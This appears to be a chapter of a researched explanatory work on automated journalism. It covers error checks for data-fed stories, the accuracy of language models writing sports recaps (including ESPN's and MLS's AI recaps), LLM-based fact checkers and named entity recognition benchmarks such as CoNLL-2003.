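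A range check takes almost no time to run, but somebody has to choose the limit. Diakopoulos gives a 90% drop in a share price as an example of the anomalies that AP's system catches. Netflix's apparent fall of 71% would have passed a 90% limit, as would the overnight drop from about $700 to $98, which is 86%. A 50% limit would have stopped the story, along with many true ones about companies that had lost half their value. If 5% of AP's 3,700 stories a quarter crossed that limit, an editor would have 185 to check. At two minutes each, that would take about six hours, mostly spent confirming correct stories. The check also would not catch a believable number inserted by someone tampering with a feed, a risk that Diakopoulos raises.

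Checking whether the parts of a record agree causes fewer false alarms. In the record of Northbridge Town's 2–1 win, the goals listed for each team should add up to the score. If the supplier rearranged its columns and the program read the score as 1–2, the goals would no longer match the score and the program could stop. Such format changes are a common problem with data that programs collect from websites, according to Tow Center's *For News Organizations*. A similar rule for wildfires would compare the map coordinates with the named county. It would have caught the error in the Ventura County fire record if the record still had its New Mexico coordinates.

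For earthquakes, a date check could reject any event dated in the future or more than an hour in the past. This would have stopped the report of the 1925 earthquake with almost no extra work, though it would also block a true report that arrived late. For earnings stories, a list of announced share splits could serve the same purpose. Netflix announced its split three weeks ahead, so AP had time to adjust the January price and the forecast.

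A second source is a stronger check, but it has to be independent. An editor who looked for confirmation of the Ventura County fire could have found it on Hoodline, which had copied the Bee. Instruments can also share a fault. In December 2025 the USGS's early warning system sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. The system had readings from five seismometers, but the same communications failure had made three of the readings false, according to the USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026).

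Waiting is often enough to avoid publishing an error, because the first source may correct itself. In August 2026 an institute in Chengdu, China, issued an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground began to shake. Two seconds later it lowered its estimate to 3.7, according to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026), which gave China's official figure as 4.7. False USGS alerts, which distant earthquakes sometimes trigger, usually last longer. In several cases listed in USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, staff cancelled the false events within 5 to 15 minutes.

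Whether a newsroom can hold a story for fifteen minutes to check it depends on its readers. Reuters and Bloomberg sell instant headlines to traders, who would have little use for late ones. AP's earnings stories went out five minutes to an hour after a company's announcement, according to Diakopoulos, so there was time to check them. An article about a magnitude 3.7 earthquake can also wait.

If a newsroom doesn't wait, its program should at least keep checking the source and flag any story whose record disappears. That would have flagged the Bee's leftover articles. Automatic removal is riskier. In 2011 a USGS analyst accidentally deleted the record of a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake in San Leandro, California, and it was missing for about 40 minutes. In 2015 the USGS deleted several false earthquakes, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers, so a program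 that relied on those notices would have left its stories up.

Of the four checks, only holding unusual events for an editor brings in someone who can ask why a number looks odd. The Norwegian News Agency decided not to produce automated stories about football matches with some exceptional feature. This does little harm, since a reporter will want to cover such a match anyway. Delaying an earthquake story is much more harmful, because the most unusual event in the feed, such as a real magnitude 6.8 near Santa Barbara, would also be the one readers most urgently needed to know about. The USGS has the same problem with its own alerts and says stricter standards hold back real earthquakes. For a large quake, it is probably better to check the date, publish at once and say in the first sentence that no seismologist has reviewed the reading.

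Company results are less urgent for most readers, so holding a story makes more sense there, but it is hard to know which stories to hold. One useful test is to compare last year's revenue as the company reports it now with the figure the newsroom stored a year ago. If they differ by more than rounding, the company has probably restated its accounts. The test will also stop some stories over trivial reclassifications, and it won't detect a merger, for which the newsroom needs a separate list of completed deals. No such rule can catch something that isn't recorded in the data, like the spectator's collapse that stopped play at Northbridge.

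## Sports reports written by language models

A trained model writes each report from scratch, using patterns learned from human-written texts, while a template system selects from sentences that someone has already approved. Both are forms of data-to-text generation, the researchers' term for producing prose from structured data. A newsroom that uses a model can't approve the sentences in advance, but it doesn't have to foresee every kind of match.

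### One word at a time

Suppose a model is given the record of a fictional match, Northbridge Town's 2–1 win over Ashford Rovers, and has so far written "In the 88th minute Okafor". It calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. "Scored" might get 50%, "headed" 20% and "struck" 10%. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Some systems can also copy a name or number from the record, which helps with players who were not in the model's training data.

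The record doesn't show how Okafor scored. If reporters described a fifth of all goals as headers, and the records never showed which ones, the model can learn only that "headed" is right about a fifth of the time. A program that picks words in proportion to their probability will describe 20 goals in every 100 as headers. The choice has no connection with how the player scored, so only about 4 of those 20 goals will have been headers, and the other 16 descriptions will be false.

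If the program always picks the most probable word, it will write "scored" every time and avoid this mistake. That doesn't help when the most probable word is a wrong name or number.

### What a model learns from reporters

A Finnish experiment with ice hockey shows where the extra facts come from. Kanerva, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2019), in *Template-free Data-to-Text Generation of Finnish Sports News*, paired match reports from the Finnish news agency STT with the official statistics, which list the final score, goals, penalties and saves. The reporters had included much more. One report on a 4–0 win by the club Blues quotes both coaches and describes how a defender scored from his own rebound. It also mentions that Stephane Veilleux was playing his first match in the league, while the statistics show only that he assisted with a goal.

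In thousands of such training pairs, the report contains this information but the record does not. The model therefore learns to include such details in match reports, whether or not they are true. Early versions of the Finnish system did this.

Kanerva and colleagues responded by changing the training text. Over about six weeks, one person matched passages in the reports to events in the statistics, deleted what the statistics could not support and reworded the rest. For example, a neutral word replaced "slapshot", and a player who "did not manage to score more than one goal" became a player who scored one goal. The editing reduced the text from about 602,000 words and punctuation marks to about 85,000.

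A separate program learned from the same reports which events to mention. The researchers scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its choices that the journalists had also made) and recall (the share of the journalists' choices that it found). The program scored 98% for final results, 70% for goals and 20% for penalties. Journalists mentioned only about 8% of penalties, and evidently little in the statistics indicated which ones mattered.

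The finished system wrote reports on 59 games. Of the 510 events in them, 78 contained a factual error, or about 1.3 per report. The most common errors were wrong names (25), wrong types of goal or wrong running scores (24) and wrong times (14). In one game Annina Rajahuhta scored from a pass by Linda Välimäki, and the model credited the goal to "Linda Rajahuhta". The same report began with the club Ilves beating Ilves, when Blues had won in overtime. Cleaning the training text had removed a reason for the model to invent details, but it could still misreport facts in its input.

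The researchers first adjusted the system to raise its BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording overlaps with a human report. The versions with higher scores read better but made more factual mistakes, so the researchers chose the final settings by hand. Overlap scores are still commonly used to evaluate generated sports news, according to Xu, Ma and colleagues' (2026) survey of research on large models in sport.

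Two STT journalists then edited the reports. One turned them into drafts for customers to finish, making changes equal to about 10% of the words. The other prepared them for immediate publication, labelled as machine-generated, and made changes equal to 22%. Correcting only facts and grammar had required changes equal to less than 6%, so most of the editing needed for publication was to reduce repetition, improve flow and add missing information.

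### Counting false statements

To compare systems, researchers need a consistent way to count mistakes. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three people mark every false passage in a story and put it into one of six categories. The paper illustrates the method with a five-sentence report on a basketball game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns, assembled from the output of several systems and edited for simplicity.

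| Category | In the example | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect number | The first-half score was 59–42 to the Grizzlies | It was 46–52 |
| Incorrect name | The game was on Monday | It was on Wednesday |
| Incorrect word | Marc Gasol was "leading" the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley led them with 24 |
| Context error | Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", straight after the sentence on Gasol | Thomas played for the Suns |
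| Not checkable | Thomas was averaging 19 points so far that season | Sources give averages for whole seasons, not up to a given date |
| Other | None | |

The example has 12 errors, although the winner and the final score are right. The context error is the hardest to catch by comparing a story with its data, because the sentence about Thomas can match the record exactly and mislead only through its position in the story.

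Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error if it is false in the real world, even if the data could not have supported it. By that rule, the invented header at Northbridge is an error only if Okafor used a foot. A count of hallucinations would include it either way. Error totals also depend on how annotators mark each mistake. If a story gives one player's 30 points and 6 rebounds to a teammate, an annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Under the instructions, annotators choose whichever gives fewer errors.

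In 2020 the method found 418 errors in 21 basketball stories from three systems published between 2017 and 2020, or about 20 errors per story. The stories averaged 289 words, so the rate was 6.9 errors per 100 words. Numbers accounted for 184 of the errors, names for 105 and other words for 80. *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) reports that even the best story had seven. These systems predate ChatGPT and could produce incoherent text, such as a sentence from the pilot tests that described "a commanding Game 1 loss to give the Suns a 118-0 record".

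The figures are now of historical interest, but the time needed for checking still matters. An experienced person needed up to 30 minutes to fact-check a 300-word story, long enough for a sports reporter to write one.

### Thirty NBA games

*Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, October 2025) is the most detailed test of modern language models on match reports. It used 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025, with a mix of close finishes and heavy defeats. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B the full play-by-play record of each game, which runs to more than 450 events, and asked for a summary of about 450 words. Both models came out before the games, so neither could have seen reports of them in training.

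Each model received every game in three formats:

- The original log describes each event in a short phrase, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft".
- The table has one row per event, with separate columns for the player, the action, the distance and the running score.
- The JSON version holds the same facts in labelled fields nested inside one another, so that everything about one shot stays together.

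Two models each summarized 30 games using three data formats, producing 180 summaries in which the researchers marked 3,312 errors. The rates below are the researchers' own, in errors per 100 words. Multiplying a rate by the model's average summary length (408 words for Llama and 505 for Qwen) and dividing by 100 gives the approximate number of errors per summary. For example, Llama with JSON made about 9 errors per summary (2.17 × 408 ÷ 100).

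| Model | Format | Errors per 100 words | Errors per summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original log | 7.05 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Table | 3.20 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | JSON | 2.17 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Original log | 6.04 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Table | 2.92 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | JSON | 2.14 | 11 |

Switching from the log to JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant with either structured format, so a newsroom using these models would have gained far more from reorganising its data than from switching from one to the other. However, a game took up 70,000 to 80,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in JSON, compared with 13,000 in the log.

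All 180 summaries contained errors. The lowest rate in any summary was 1.06 errors per 100 words, or about five in a summary of average length.

Some of the improvement probably came from better information rather than layout. The structured versions gave players' full names, while the log shortens first names to initials, so the models had to fill them in. Qwen sometimes named players who were on neither team.

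Other mistakes involved arithmetic. Llama wrote that a basket would "tie the game at 130–129" when the score was 123–123. It also reported a 10–0 run during a spell when one team scored 6 points and the other scored 7. Llama added up individual players' points, which was against the instructions given to both models in the prompt. Both models occasionally credited LeBron James with baskets that a less famous teammate had scored. The researchers had set the models to favour the most probable next word, so random choice does not explain these errors.

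A newsroom could remove much of the arithmetic from the model's task by having an ordinary program calculate the leads, runs and totals first, as a template system does. The model would then only have to put the results into words.

The totals give serious and trivial errors equal weight, so calling a jump shot a layup counts as much as naming the wrong winner. They also include opinionated phrases such as "pivotal moment", which make up about 7% of Llama's errors and 16% of Qwen's. One of the researchers marked all 180 summaries, and a second person independently marked nine. They agreed on 96% of the number errors but only 31% of the opinionated phrases, so the counts of number errors are the most reliable.

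### Tests of newer models

Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable error count for models released in 2026. The closest recent test is *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026). It tests models from 2025 on 100 ice hockey games and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to count the errors.

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 errors per summary and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.63. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B further on about 40,000 examples, each pairing a set of facts with a human-written text that stated them. None of the examples came from the hockey data. Its average fell to 0.02, or two errors per 100 summaries.

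This supports the lesson from Finland that models add less information that isn't in the data when their training texts stick to the data. But the same training slightly raised the hockey error rate of the smallest Qwen3 model, from 1.38 to 1.49, and made Qwen3-32B less accurate when describing mobile phones.

The low hockey figures don't show that models can now report basketball accurately, because a hockey record in this test averaged 335 tokens, while even the shortest version of an NBA game had 13,000. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2024, so a newsroom's error rates on NBA games would probably be lower now, but only a new count would show by how much. An editor could get a rough estimate by fact-checking 20 of the newsroom's own reports, which would take ten hours at half an hour each.

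### Using a second model as a checker

Because checking by hand is slow, researchers have tried using another model to find the errors. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's error counts with those of human annotators, who marked 240 texts on hockey, weather and other subjects. The two agreed closely on which systems made more errors, with a correlation above 0.90. This is more reassuring for researchers than for editors, because a checker that missed a third of the errors in every system's reports would still rank the systems correctly but let those errors reach readers.

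AX Semantics, the German company behind the automated election articles of 2016, tested a narrower kind of check, described in *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System* (Chen, Heininger and colleagues, 2025). Its staff wrote rules for basketball reports in English and used software to translate the rules into three other languages, which introduced mistakes. GPT-4 then checked ten reports per language for grammar and spelling errors. Each suggestion pointed to the rule that had produced the faulty words, so an editor could correct the rule itself.

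| Language | Precision | Recall | Revisions judged to be improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 94% | 92% | 59% |
| German | 96% | 55% | 31% |
| Spanish | 98% | 85% | 62% |

When GPT-4 flagged a passage, it was nearly always right by this measure, but it missed almost half of the faulty German text. Many of its revisions were no better than the original, and some changed sentences that were already correct. Chen and colleagues therefore have a person decide on each suggestion. The results may overstate GPT-4's performance because GPT-4 itself decided which passages were really wrong. Any mistake it can't recognise would have been neither flagged nor counted as missed.

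The German system also has nothing to do with facts. "Ashford Rovers beat Northbridge Town 2–1" is false, but its grammar is perfect.

*SUMMIR* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) checked facts against news articles instead of match data. Four language models extracted about 281,000 short statements from articles about 800 cricket, soccer, basketball and baseball matches. The researchers assessed a sample from 20 matches per sport with two automatic measures. The first, which compares the names in a statement and the relations between them with the source article, gave the models scores of 88% to 97%. The second, which estimates whether the article implies the statement, gave the same models 50% to 72%.

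GPT-4o's soccer statements, for instance, scored 95% on the first measure and 60% on the second. The second measures consistency, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the statements were false. But an editor who saw only the 95% would be much more confident about publishing than one who saw only the 60%. GPT-4o also served as a checker, and its own statements received the highest scores in every sport. It may have been the best of the four, or its checks may have been biased towards its own wording.

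### ESPN's recaps

ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, has published game recaps written by language models since September 2024. It started with the Premier Lacrosse League and the National Women's Soccer League (NWSL), presenting the recaps as extra coverage of "under-served sports". Each recap carries the byline "ESPN Generative AI Services", and an editor reviews it before publication. ESPN's promotional graphic for the launch gave the wrong date for an NWSL match and the wrong record for one team, according to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash*, and the company had to replace the graphic.

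In the first week, the San Diego Wave lost 4–1 to the North Carolina Courage in Alex Morgan's last professional match. Morgan, a two-time World Cup winner, played 15 minutes, took a penalty kick, removed her cleats at midfield and waved in tears to a crowd chanting her name. ESPN's 215-word recap did not mention her and named her teammate Kennedy Wesley as the standout player. Awful Announcing (2024), a site that covers sports media, acknowledged that everything in the recap might be factually accurate. ESPN added Morgan to the recap about 12 hours later.

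The original recap could have had no errors under Thomson and Reiter's method, because their categories cover false or misleading statements, and leaving out the main story of the evening is a failure of news judgement. Checking the text against the match data would not have exposed the omission either, unless the data marked the match as Morgan's last. ESPN knew the match was significant, because it ran a separate article about Morgan by its soccer writer Jeff Kassouf. The editor who reviewed the recap either didn't make the connection or decided that it didn't matter.

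ESPN later extended the recaps to college baseball and softball, the NBA's development league and the NBA Summer League, where teams try out young players. In July 2026 the Houston Rockets beat the Denver Nuggets 97–86 in a Summer League game, but the headline on ESPN's recap was "Rockets' Thornton sparks Nuggets to win". The error stayed up from Saturday to Monday. The first correction left out a word and read "Thornton sparks Rockets in over Nuggets", and a second correction fixed the headline, according to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026).

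This was false, and ESPN's own score page for the game, *Denver Nuggets vs Houston Rockets*, had the right result. ESPN said AI was not at fault and a person had made editing mistakes. A spokesperson added that no article goes out "without an editor reading it and manually publishing it". It is unclear from this explanation whether the editor wrote the wrong headline or approved one the model had written. Either way, the human review that ESPN offers as its safeguard failed on the most basic fact in the story, the result.

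Software could have caught this error more easily than the Morgan omission, but not just by searching for the winner's name, because the headline contains "Rockets". A safer method is to fill in the result by rule, as in "Rockets beat Nuggets 97–86", and let the model or an editor write the rest of the story. A rule like that would not have prevented ESPN's Morgan omission, because it can't identify a farewell match as worth covering.

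### Major League Soccer and the case for more coverage

Unlike ESPN, Major League Soccer (MLS) published AI-generated recaps without an editor's review. After matches on October 11, 2025, its website carried recaps "created by MLS Generative AI", with a notice that editorial staff had not reviewed them. They covered the Vancouver Whitecaps' win over Orlando City and Inter Miami's win over Atlanta United. Front Office Sports reported in *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* (2025) that a recap of a third match appeared in Google's results but led to an error page. The league did not respond to questions. Critics objected to the lack of checking and the thin writing, not to any particular false statement. Awful Announcing described short accounts of key moments "with little detail".

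The notice was truthful, but it left readers to check the recap and gave them little help in doing so. The people who needed the recap were those who hadn't watched the match, so they couldn't judge whether it was accurate.

The main argument for model-written recaps, as for earlier automated stories, is that the matches would otherwise go unreported. ESPN said it could cover every match in the lacrosse league and the NWSL for the first time, while its staff worked on features, analysis and breaking news. It also pointed out that it had recently hired Kassouf and the former player Ali Krieger to cover women's soccer. Paul Rabil, the president of the lacrosse league, told Front Office Sports that he saw the recaps as adding to people's work and not replacing it.

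Opponents reply that companies of this size could pay reporters instead. Defector, a sports site owned by its writers, made that case against ESPN in 2024. The soccer reporter Tom Bogert said of the MLS recaps that "it is NOT expensive to pay humans to do this". Awful Announcing questioned what fans of a neglected sport gain from a recap that misses the point of the match.

Whether the argument holds depends on what coverage would exist without the software. It is strongest for something like a college softball game that no reporter attends, where the only alternative to a model's recap may be a page of statistics. It is weaker for the Summer League game with the wrong headline, because the fan site Denver Stiffs published its own detailed report with the right score. It hardly applies to Inter Miami, Lionel Messi's club. Beatline Sports publishes daily AI-generated posts and podcasts about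 every team in eight professional leagues, as well as college football and men's college basketball. The argument can't justify that network either, because many of those teams already have reporters following them all season. Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026) calls the network's output worthless.

The matches that most need a recap are also the ones where mistakes are hardest to notice. Thousands of people knew at once that ESPN had left Alex Morgan out of a recap, but if a model credits the wrong player with the winning run in a college softball game, only people who were there are likely to spot it.

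## Finding names in general news text

Most news outside sport and company earnings reaches a newsroom as prose, in press releases, court judgments, council minutes and other outlets' stories. Before a program can use that prose to draft a brief or alert a reporter, it has to find the names in the text and mark the type of each. This task is called entity extraction, or named entity recognition.

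Cunningham (1997), in *Information Extraction*, reported that the best programs scored 96% at finding and classifying names, about as well as people did. Filling in a whole record of an event, such as who had replaced whom at a company, was much harder, with a best score of 56%. Cunningham also warned that nobody could predict how well a system would perform on a kind of text or a subject that its developers had not prepared it for. Even a system that only found names would need some changes to move from financial news to other news.

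### From name lists to language models

Take an invented news item:

> Hope Lindqvist, the mayor of Northbridge, has accused Mercer Grant of dumping waste in the Ash. Lindqvist told the Northbridge Gazette that Ashford had refused to investigate. Shares in Mercer Grant fell 4%.

A local reader can tell that Mercer Grant is a company, that the Ash is a river and that "Ashford" here means the neighbouring town's council, but a program has to work this out from the words alone.

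The oldest method is to look up names in a list. Steinberger, Pouliquen and Ignat's *Navigating Multilingual News Collections Using Automatically Extracted Information* describes how NewsExplorer, a European Commission system that covered news in eight languages by 2005, used this method. A program that relies on a list can find Northbridge but will miss the new mayor, Lindqvist, until someone adds the name. NewsExplorer therefore also looked for phrases that tend to accompany a person's name, such as "former Yugoslav president". Spelling also varies. In Estonian, London can appear as "Londonit" and New York as "New Yorgile", so the developers gave the program lists of endings to try. For some Arabic and Russian names, the database contained more than sixty spellings.

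Hand-written rules are usually right about the names they find, but they miss more names than trained systems do. They also take specialists months to write, according to *Data Curation APIs* (Beheshti, Tabebordbar and colleagues, 2016).

A trained tagger learns from articles in which people have marked the names, then labels every word in a new text. In the example, it should label "Hope" and "Lindqvist" as parts of a person's name, and "the", "mayor" and "of" as words outside any name. Early taggers relied on clues such as capital letters, word endings and neighbouring words. Newer ones start from a model that has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text (pre-training). Developers then train the model further on the labelled articles (fine-tuning). Such a tagger has a good chance of finding Lindqvist without a list, because "the mayor of" follows the name.

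An editor can instruct a language model to "List every person, organisation and place in this text." This requires no labelled articles, and the editor can add another type, such as rivers or court cases, by changing the instruction. But the model writes its list word by word, like any other text, so it can omit a name or put it under the wrong type.

### Scoring a tagger on the example

Suppose a tagger gives these answers for the item about the Ash:

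| Name in the text | Correct type | Tagger's answer | Right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hope Lindqvist | Person | "Lindqvist", person | No, incomplete |
| Northbridge | Place | Place | Yes |
| Mercer Grant (first mention) | Organisation | Person | No |
| Ash | Place | None | No, missed |
| Lindqvist | Person | Person | Yes |
| Northbridge Gazette | Organisation | Organisation | Yes |
| Ashford | Organisation | Place | No |
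| Mercer Grant (second mention) | Organisation | Organisation | Yes |

The tagger gave seven answers and four were right, so its precision is 4 ÷ 7 = 57%. The text has eight names, counting repeats, so its recall is 4 ÷ 8 = 50%. Their harmonic mean is the F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.571 × 0.5 ÷ (0.571 + 0.5) = 0.53, or 53%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A program that returned only "Northbridge" would have 100% precision and 12.5% recall. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 56%, but the F1 is 22%.

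Under the usual scoring rule, an answer counts only if it has the whole name and the right type. "Lindqvist" without "Hope" therefore lowers both precision and recall, although it would do no harm in a program that alerts a reporter to any story about the mayor. The mistake about Mercer Grant is more serious, because a program that drafts a brief from these labels could write that the mayor had accused a local man of dumping waste.

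### Why a basketball system does not transfer

Sports systems avoid most of these mistakes because their developers can list the names in advance. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Assisted Automatic Sports News Writing*, built a basketball system around a database of 30 teams, 4,027 current and former players and 1,836 entries for games. The database has only three types of entity and four types of relationship.

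The system also needs little analysis of events. It subtracts the visiting team's score from the home team's score throughout the game and finds when the difference was highest and lowest. If those two values are more than eight points apart, it treats the game as one with a large swing and chooses a matching description, such as a team losing its lead and later closing the gap.

Little of this would help with the item about the Ash. Lindqvist may have taken office last month and not yet be on any list of names, and no list will contain all the witnesses, victims and new companies in tomorrow's stories. General news also has no running score to show which sentence matters most. A program could have a template for accusations, with gaps for the accuser and the accused, but it would need other templates for resignations, floods and mergers, and there is no obvious limit to the kinds of events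 it would have to cover.

Familiar names can also be ambiguous. In a basketball database, Washington and Houston are always teams, so a simple lookup correctly labels both names in "Washington beat Houston". In "Washington warned Houston", Washington is probably the US government, and Houston could be the city's authorities or a person. The lookup would still label both as teams. If the program also treated every sentence naming two teams as a game result, it would report a game that never took place.

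Beheshti and colleagues give a similar pair of sentences, "England won the World Cup" and "The World Cup took place in England". Early competitions for extraction programs, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded, avoided the difficulty by always counting England as a location, but Beheshti and colleagues point out that this rule is not much use in sport.

### Teams and cities in CoNLL-2003

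Many published scores for English come from CoNLL-2003, a dataset that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder describe in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. The dataset consists of Reuters stories from 1996, with 946 articles for training, 216 for tuning and 231 for the final test. Annotators at the University of Antwerp marked persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous group that includes events and adjectives such as "Italian". Sixteen systems entered the original 2003 competition, and the best had an F1 of 88.8%. Eleven of the teams supplemented the training articles with name lists.

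Much of the test is sport, although it is often used to represent general news. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) classified 101 of the 231 test articles as sport, 67 as economic news and 63 as world events. Many of the sports articles are lists of results or fixtures with almost no full sentences.

The labelling rules oddly treat clubs and national teams differently. Annotators were supposed to mark a city's name as an organisation when it stands for a club, as in "Washington beat Houston", but a country's name as a location when it stands for a national team, as in "Japan beat Syria". They also departed from these rules in 41 fixtures with the form "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", where they marked the second team as a location. A tagger that labels Buffalo as an organisation therefore loses marks for a sensible answer.

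Rueda and colleagues also broke down the scores by subject. LUKE, one of the strongest taggers, had an F1 of 95.9% on sport, 94.7% on world events and 89.2% on economic news. The lead for sport disappears in articles written in full sentences, where LUKE scored 94.6% on sport and 94.7% on world events. This suggests that a tagger trained on mixed news can handle general stories about as well as sports stories. A sports system is hard to transfer because it depends on a fixed list of names and a running score. LUKE scored lowest, at 75.4%, on economic articles that consist of tables, such as market prices. For a newsroom extracting company names from these tables, the overall F1 of 94.4% would be a poor guide to the error rate.

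Mistakes in the test's labels also affect the scores. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) changed 7% of the labels. The original annotators had, for example, marked the betting company William Hill as a person. Rücker and Akbik also marked national teams, like clubs, as organisations. They found that 47% of a leading tagger's apparent errors on the older labels were correct answers. On the corrected version, the best taggers reached an F1 of 97.1%.

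### The same taggers on news from 2020

The articles in CoNLL-2003 are now thirty years old, and few of the people in them are still in the news. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested how much this matters. They collected Reuters articles from December 5 to 7, 2020, almost exactly 24 years after most of the original test articles, and labelled them the same way. Then they trained more than 20 models on the 1996 training articles and scored each one on both test sets.

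| Tagger | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0% | 72.6% |
| Stanford NLP | 88.3% | 76.6% |
| BERT-Large | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| LUKE | 94.3% | 95.3% |

BiLSTM-CRF, a design from 2016, scores less than two points below RoBERTa-Large on the old test but more than 20 points below it on the news from 2020. Anyone choosing between them by their published scores would have missed most of this difference.

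The age of the pre-training text explains part of the gap. The ELMo model was pre-trained on news published up to 2011, and its F1 on the articles from 2020 was 87.1%. When Liu and Ritter repeated the pre-training with news from 2016 to 2019, the score rose to 90.8%, although the labelled articles still came from 1996. Age can't explain all of the gap, because BiLSTM-CRF used pre-training text from as late as 2014 and did much worse than the original ELMo. Larger models and newer designs were also less affected by the change.

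Liu and Ritter found no evidence that developers had tuned their taggers to the old test, even though they had used it for almost twenty years. Each extra point on the 1996 articles corresponded to an average gain of 2.7 points on the newer ones.

The results suggest that newsrooms can still use old labelled articles as long as the underlying model is recent. Both tests consist of Reuters stories, so they don't show whether a tagger will work on council minutes or police statements. A score of 100% is also not a realistic target. When Liu and Ritter scored one annotator's labels against the other's, the F1 was 96.2%, only about a point above LUKE's.

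### Language models against trained taggers

In the most systematic recent comparison, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (January 2026), Zhan, Wang and Huang fine-tuned eight openly available language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each. They compared the results with published scores for specialised taggers and for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that other researchers had prompted without fine-tuning. Besides CoNLL-2003, they used OntoNotes 5.0, which has 18 entity types instead of four.

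| Method | F1 on CoNLL-2003 | F1 on OntoNotes 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic BERT tagger | 91.7% | 89.2% |
| Best specialised tagger on each test | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples and a checking step | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to put brackets around names | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to give character positions | 63.2% | 53.3% |

A fine-tuned language model did about as well as the best specialised taggers. Prompting alone gave lower scores, especially when the model had to choose among 18 entity types. When Zhan and colleagues gave their own eight models five examples each instead of fine-tuning them, the scores were also far lower.

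The last two rows of the table show how much the answer format matters. In the bracket format, the model copies the sentence and marks each name. In the other format, it has to give each name's position, such as characters 63 to 67. Language models are bad at counting characters, and Llama's score on CoNLL-2003 was about 30 points lower with this format. An ordinary program can work out the positions from the bracketed text, so the model doesn't need to produce them.

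CoNLL-2003 has been online for years, so the models' pre-training data may include its articles and answers. To test for memorised answers, Zhan and colleagues replaced the labels for person, organisation and so on with the letters A to D. The average score changed by less than 0.2 points, so the models were probably not reproducing memorised pairs of names and labels.

The two kinds of system also make different mistakes. Missed names made up 45.5% of the errors of BERT-MRC, a specialised tagger, but only 13.7% of Llama's. Llama more often gave a name the wrong type (38.2% of its errors) or marked words that the test doesn't count as a name (25.2%). Llama's mistakes are easier to correct, because an editor can spot a wrong label in a list of results but has to reread the article to find a missing name. Neither system returned a name that wasn't in the text. That is reassuring after the invented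 and misattributed names in model-written match reports, though copying a sentence and adding brackets is a much more constrained task than writing a report.

Some of the errors counted against Llama may not be mistakes. In a sentence about a contract to play for New South Wales "in the Super 12", it marked "Super 12", a rugby competition, as a miscellaneous name. The test counts this as wrong, although that category is meant to include events. Today's leading models are much more capable than those in this comparison and would probably do better from a prompt alone. They would still be marked wrong wherever the test's conventions differ from ordinary usage, so an editor who prompts one should spell out the newsroom's own rules, such as whether "Japan" in a match report is a team or a country.

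### English-language news from other parts of the world

A tagger trained on British or American news has fewer clues for recognizing names from elsewhere. For *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (2024), Shan, Bauer and colleagues collected 1,075 English-language articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and from Indigenous news outlets in Oceania and Canada. They trained one RoBERTa tagger on CoNLL-2003 alone and another on CoNLL-2003 plus 70% of the new collection, keeping the test articles separate.

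| Test articles | F1 after training on CoNLL-2003 | F1 after training on both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Asia | 85.2% | 92.3% |
| Latin America | 83.2% | 89.7% |
| Africa | 83.1% | 89.3% |
| Middle East | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Indigenous outlets | 76.1% | 87.3% |

The tagger split the name of the South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol, labelling the first and last parts as two separate people and skipping the middle. In another sentence, Australia's prime minister was "at Garma", an Indigenous cultural festival, and the tagger labelled Garma as a place. When Shan and colleagues replaced the word with "Thanksgiving", the label was correct. The rest of the sentence was the same both times, so the unfamiliar word caused the error.

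To test whether the new names were simply too recent for the CoNLL-2003 articles, which date from 1996, Shan and colleagues added labelled news from 2020 to the training articles. The score on the worldwide collection rose only from 83.3% to 84.6%, while adding regional articles raised it to 90.1%.

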